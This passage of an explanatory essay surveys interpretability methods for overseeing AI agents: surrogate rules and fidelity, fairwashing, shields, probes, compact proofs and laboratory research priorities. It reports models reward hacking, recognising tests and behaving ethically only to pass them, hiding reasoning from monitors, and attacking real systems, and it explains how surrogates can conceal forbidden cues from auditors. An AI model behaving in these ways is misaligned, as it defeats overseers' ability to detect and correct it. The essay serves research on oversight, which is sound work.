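- The model reverses the effect of an established risk factor.
- The predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It didn't know which were flawed and could only ask for predictions. In each audit it wrote a surrogate formula and a list of problems.

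The surrogates had an average *R*² of 0.976, but they were long, with a median of 128 terms. A 42-term formula of the kind an analyst might fit reached 0.959. The surrogates fit the neural networks worst, at 0.941, where a typical error would turn a predicted risk of 50 percent into about 43 or 57 percent. Giving the auditor the networks' weights made almost no difference. Liu and Yang describe the surrogates as something a program can test, rather than an account a clinician can read at a glance.

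The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It missed only one of the 24 flaws, the smallest of the reversed effects, in every run. It listed the planted flaw first in all but one of the successful runs. The lists were long, though, averaging 10 problems for a flawed model and 17 for a clean one. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described something in the model that was too small or too local to pass, but 15 percent of all checkable reports matched nothing the program could find.

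This is good evidence that an auditor can find large flaws through queries alone. But the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The subgroups were also easy to reach with queries, since each held between 6 and 13 percent of the patients, making them roughly a thousand times as common as the deleted tests.

A faithful description of a model also reproduces the model's errors. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of random pairs of facts.

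### Language models as stand-ins for each other

Outsiders can query many of the leading language models but can't look inside them, so they often study open models instead and hope that the findings carry over. The open model serves as a surrogate, although it is no simpler than the original. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with eleven models from four families. Most were older models such as GPT-4o, because several newer families don't provide the probabilities that the method needs.

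In one study, researchers asked each model yes/no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the preference changed, which indicates how far the answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variation in one model's numbers the other's could explain. The median was 0.718 for the preferences, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Noise can't account for the lower agreement on sentences, because repeating the measurement gave at least 0.913.

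The comparison overstates how well the models agree on answers, which weakens the case that they agree for different reasons. Much of the 0.718 arises because most models can tell questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the median falls to 0.498 for preferences, compared with 0.428 for the effects of deletions. Among questions whose correct answer is no, the two medians are about equal. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the models agreed better about which sentences mattered than about how strongly to favour the answer.

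Averaging also obscures cases where a stand-in works well. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the other cases and 29 percent by chance. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify when it was a reliable stand-in.

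Similar internal activity was also a poor guide to behavior. The open models distributed their attention over a passage in almost the same way, with a median agreement of 0.904, but one model's attention explained practically none of the variation in another's responses to deletions.

### How a surrogate can hide a forbidden cue

Rules fitted to a single model can also give conflicting reasons. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked law students which cues a model should and shouldn't use to predict which defendants are too risky to release on bail. They then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also wrote three sets of rules that imitate the classifier. They showed each of 41 of the students either the classifier's own rules or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would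 trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation 1 | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation 2 | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation 3 | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each row has only about ten students, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the rules showed only correlations.

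The imitations work because other cues can stand in for race and gender. In the extreme case, two numbers are equal for everyone in the data. The classifier checks whether the second number is at least zero, and the imitation applies the same test to the first. Fidelity is 100 percent, although the classifier never uses the first number. Detecting the difference would require data on someone whose two numbers differ.

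Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove how well an imitation can do when the stand-ins are imperfect. Suppose that the best unrestricted rule disagrees with the classifier in a share *a* of cases, and that the best model without the forbidden cues disagrees with it in a share *r*. The unrestricted rule then disagrees with this clean model in at most *a* + *r* of cases. Now suppose that banning the forbidden cues from a rule that imitates the clean model costs a further share *s*. The resulting rule disagrees with the clean model in at most *a* + *r* + *s* of cases, and therefore with the original classifier in at most

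*a* + 2*r* + *s*.

If *a* is 1 percent and the other two are half a percent each, a rule that looks entirely acceptable has a fidelity of at least 97.5 percent.

Someone can exploit this to make a model look fairer than it is. *Fairwashing* (2019) uses its title to mean presenting a surrogate that is faithful to a model but much less unfair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that this worked across a range of datasets and model types, with little loss of fidelity. For example, suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 40 more women and otherwise copies the model has a gap of only 12 points, yet it matches the model's decisions for 96 percent of applicants.

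One check is to measure fidelity separately for each group. Here it would be 100 percent for men and 92 percent for women, a difference that should raise suspicion. But another surrogate could approve 20 fewer men and 20 more women. The gap would still be 12 points, but fidelity would be 96 percent in both groups, so the check would not flag it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the check and warns that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely.

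Conflicting explanations can arise without bad intentions. A program that searches only for high fidelity may return a rule based on correlated cues instead of one based on the cues the agent actually uses. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows that even policies that behave identically on the property under study can represent the situation differently internally.

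Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people query the surrogate. They gave six more students a tool that could, for example, show the classifier's rules separately for each race, and only one of them trusted the classifier. This works if the user already suspects the right cue. A more direct test of whether the original model uses a cue is to change that cue, hold the others fixed, and rerun the model.

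### Measuring the errors that matter

Researchers who extract rules can accept most of these criticisms and reply that average fidelity is the wrong measure. An overseer can give more weight to serious errors. If missing one deleted test counts as much as a thousand ordinary errors, the fidelity of the tree that never deletes tests drops from 99.99 percent to about 91 percent. VIPER already weights states by how harmful a wrong action would be, and trains its trees on the states they reach themselves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) presents this approach as the remedy for trees that drift off course when they naively copy the agent, but still calls for physical tests that go beyond the total reward.

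The difficulty is that VIPER weights each mistake using the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth. If the agent's training never penalised deleting tests, the agent may estimate that deleting them is harmless, and VIPER then gives little weight to whether the tree predicts deletions correctly. The overseer then has to specify how serious a deletion is, which requires having thought of the danger.

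An overseer who knows which states are dangerous can save a lot of work by sampling them deliberately. Suppose the agent deletes tests only after several failed repairs, and then only one time in ten. An overseer who sets up that situation needs 29 samples, rather than 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a deletion.

When nobody knows which inputs trigger bad behaviour, the overseer can have a program search for them or can extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates. A language model that randomises its answers has some probability of answering any query harmfully, even if it gives no harmful answers in the test. The method estimates this probability for each test query and uses the highest estimates to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of queries that users will send. The forecast assumes that users' queries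 resemble the test queries, which a search doesn't have to assume, though it needs other assumptions.

Finally, a surrogate can come with a statement of where it fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable fit and flagging regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable. For the drones, the report would flag crowded areas, so the overseer could test the networks directly in those areas and rely on the trees elsewhere. This works only if the failures share a recognisable feature. The short rules that Gao and colleagues extracted from text classifiers missed about a third of the classifiers' mistakes, and nobody can flag "texts that the classifier gets wrong" as a region without already knowing the right labels.

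## Overseeing an agent that no short rule describes

An overseer still has options if extraction produces only a tree with thousands of nodes or a short rule that misses important cases. A person reading one node every ten seconds would need five hours to read a tree the size of the drone trees, and would forget the early nodes before finishing. But verification software can follow every path in such a tree.

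### Rules to read and rules to check

Software can check only what somebody has specified precisely. A reader of the coronary care tree might happen to notice that it sends some high-risk patients to a regular bed, but a program would report this only if somebody had already specified that such patients belong in the coronary care unit. An overseer who relies on software alone is therefore much less likely to find problems nobody expected.

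A proof about the tree also doesn't necessarily hold for the agent. One solution is to run the tree in place of the agent, as Bastani and colleagues could with Pong, so that the proof applies to the policy in use. However, the tree may perform worse than the agent.

If the network still chooses the actions, it must choose the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach, but it can differ elsewhere. Both start in the same state and act alike, so they face the same possible next states, where they act alike again. The network therefore never leaves the states covered by the proof.

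When agreement is incomplete, the same reasoning gives a bound. Let *ε* be the probability that a run of the tree includes at least one state where the network would have acted differently. Until the first such state the two runs can't be told apart, so

P(network collides) ≤ P(tree collides) + *ε*.

An overseer can estimate *ε* by running the tree and comparing its action with the network's at every step. If 3,000 runs contain no disagreement, *ε* is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The drone trees are far from this standard. Even if their disagreements came in streaks of ten steps, about a third of 200-step episodes would contain one. Farooq and Iqbal therefore had to simulate the networks instead, and they leave provably conservative bounds to future work.

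Some tools skip the tree and build the model for the verification software by querying the network directly. This avoids errors caused by differences between the tree and the network, but existing tools handle only one agent at a time.

A shield is a rule that runs alongside the agent and blocks unsafe actions. If software proves that the permitted actions never lead to a collision, and that at least one action is always permitted, the guarantee holds whatever the network has learned. A shield can be much smaller than a policy because it doesn't have to choose the best action, but it may block some good ones.

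All these proofs also assume a correct description of the environment. One exists for toy Pong, but not for the internet.

### One property at a time

A shield works with a partial description, and an overseer who only wants to predict an agent can often use one too. Suppose an agent maintains software and the overseer worries about its spending. The agent uses the parity of 21 yes/no cues to decide which of two files to edit first. It buys computing time if a job is waiting and a manager has approved the purchase. Because of the parity rule, an exact decision tree for the whole policy needs more than two million leaves. A tree that only predicts whether the agent spends money needs three: no job, a job without approval, and a job with approval.

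A tree for one property, such as whether the agent spends money, never needs more leaves than a tree for the whole policy. We can make it from the policy's tree by replacing each action with "spends" or "doesn't spend" and merging neighbouring leaves that now have the same label. How many leaves merge depends on the agent. If it spent money whenever the parity was odd, no leaves would merge.

Even when no short rule predicts an agent's decisions, a short statement can be enough for oversight if it only has to hold in one direction. Suppose the agent spends only with approval and, once approved, only when the parity is odd. Predicting each purchase takes a huge decision tree, but "it never spends without approval" takes one check. Predicting a purchase whenever there is approval would be wrong in half of the approved cases, but it would never miss a purchase. For an overseer worried about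 unauthorised spending, that matters more than average fidelity.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the property in advance and be able to recognise it. For example, a command that starts a rented server spends money, even though nothing in its text refers to money. Sometimes it is easier to check an action where it takes effect. A bank that requires a manager's approval for payments doesn't need to know how the agent works.

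There is no such place to check whether an agent is cheating on a task or knows that it is being tested, so researchers increasingly look inside the network. A probe is a small formula, often a weighted sum, that turns a network's internal activity into a score for one property. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the trainers didn't intend. The company built probes that detect this signal while the agent works.

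*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how knowing about one property of a model improved a safety test. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0 percent of cases, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers needed to understand only one pattern of internal activity, which was associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, so 8 percent may not be the true rate either.

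A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) search more broadly by translating internal activity into ordinary text. One language model describes the activity, and a second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

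Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods, which adds to the work each finding requires.

### Agents built to be simple

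Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting the agent before training, for example by training a small decision tree on the task itself instead of having it copy a network. A small tree that copies an intricate strategy may capture only pieces of it, while one trained directly for the score can find a cruder strategy that fits in the tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* found that on small problems, trees with at most three checks per decision often scored close to the best possible. The method needs a complete table of how the environment responds to each action, so it can't be used for most tasks that people want capable agents to do.

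A policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. On one track, the best program took about 62 seconds per lap and the network took 54. On a harder track, the times were 159 and 110 seconds. But the programs drove more smoothly and performed better on unfamiliar tracks.

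OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried something similar with language models. The researchers forced nearly all of a model's connections to zero during training, so that each unit could take input from only a few others. The parts that handled simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

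But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model that performs equally well. If training the ordinary model cost $100 million, training the sparse one would cost at least $10 billion. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, a tiny number by current standards.

Making a network readable doesn't always require this much sacrifice. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. The new version had the same size and training data but included later design changes meant to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such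 as one for cars in general rather than several for different kinds. This is encouraging for designers, but a network of readable neurons can still have far too many for a person to read.

### What it costs to prove something about a network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the most precise measurements of how much is lost when parts of a network are left unexplained, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and they measured a proof's length by the amount of calculation.

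The longest proof runs the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Any shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

The networks give each number a share of attention that grows steeply with its size, then copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the input 62, 62, 62, 63, the shares are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 3.4, so the 63 gets 53 percent of the attention, more than the three 62s together. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

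This structure lets a proof check fewer inputs. To cover the input 10, 20, 63, 5, a proof needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. If the network is right about all of these, it must also be right about the original input. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and account for the resulting error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

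| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all of those too | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one more part, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row, and they are right 99.9 percent of the time. Only the guarantee gets weaker.

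The difference between 70.2 and 34.9 percent shows how understanding a network can improve a proof about it. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number, and each can lower the score of the right answer by up to 10 points, one only if the number is 5 and the other only if it is 60. A crude proof adds the two worst cases and allows for a loss of 20, which no input can cause. Gross and colleagues knew from their analysis which parts vary little with which numbers, so they could rearrange the sum to avoid much of this overestimate.

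A proof about a network's performance must allow for the worst case wherever parts of the network are unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points and 100 unexplained parts can each shift the score by one point in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they typically add up to about 10 points and the answer stands. But a proof that can't rule out every shift going against the right answer must allow for 100 points. In one attempt on real networks, simplifying three parts separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

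Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, this complexity is irreducible, and an overseer must either use more computing time or accept less certainty. They chose inputs of four numbers because longer ones made the exhaustive proof infeasible. With ten numbers there would be about 10^18 inputs. An agent that reads a page of text has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so anything left unexplained must weaken the guarantee.

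This happens even though the task has a one-line rule that the networks follow almost perfectly. The short rule describes their behavior, but proving that they follow it requires accounting for everything else that training left in the weights.

A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were generally higher for networks whose attention was closer to a single simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by any other method, because the grade improves with both the accuracy and the simplicity of the explanation.

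The most informative follow-up is *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues. It studies networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The proofs guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. Explanations from earlier studies had seemed reasonable but gave no useful guarantee. The speedup is modest for a much fuller account of the mechanism, and these are still toy networks.

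Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. In the example with 100 parts, this would mean allowing for a shift of perhaps 20 or 30 points instead of 100. The estimate could be much tighter, but it would no longer be a proof, and it might fail if someone searched for inputs on which the errors all go in the same direction.

### Partial explanation in the laboratories

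The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress by experiment.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

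Monitoring models' internal activity directly is becoming more urgent, partly because what a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, for example by attacking real computer systems, and people want to know why. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This is a much narrower question than how the model works.

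Internal monitors are not yet good enough to be the main defence. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic acknowledges this but says the monitors already help find problems that other monitoring may miss.

A calculation with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 90 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Stopping the agent at every alarm would be impractical, but the same monitor could be very useful as a second check. If a monitor that reads the model's text misses 20 of the 100 harmful actions, and the two monitors' misses are independent, only about two get past both.

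### Whether to keep looking for full explanations

The case against seeking a full explanation rests largely on the size of models and the time the work would take. A large model may need hundreds of thousands of active neurons to process a single token, and even the tiny networks that Gross and colleagues studied had parts they couldn't explain compactly. Laboratories release new models every few months, so a full explanation might arrive long after the model had gone out of use. Meanwhile, results from partial methods have changed how developers judged a model, as with Sonnet 4.5.

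But in that case the researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests. The best argument for full explanations is that they might reveal problems nobody has thought to look for. A collection of probes can't show that it is complete. Guarantees also depend on fuller understanding, since every unexplained part of the model loosens the bound. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect progress in the field to provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave, though they think many problems must be solved first.

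Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are readable as they are, is more optimistic about explaining whole networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

Cammarata also proposes having AI agents run the experiments at a scale people couldn't manage. This would weaken the objection about size. Although an explanation has hundreds of thousands of parts, an overseer could ask the agents to search it for anything alarming and read only what they found. The overseer would then have to trust the agents, whose own decisions may have no short description either. Spot checks would help, since a person can test whether a particular neuron does what an agent reported, but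 it is much harder to check that the agents haven't left something out.
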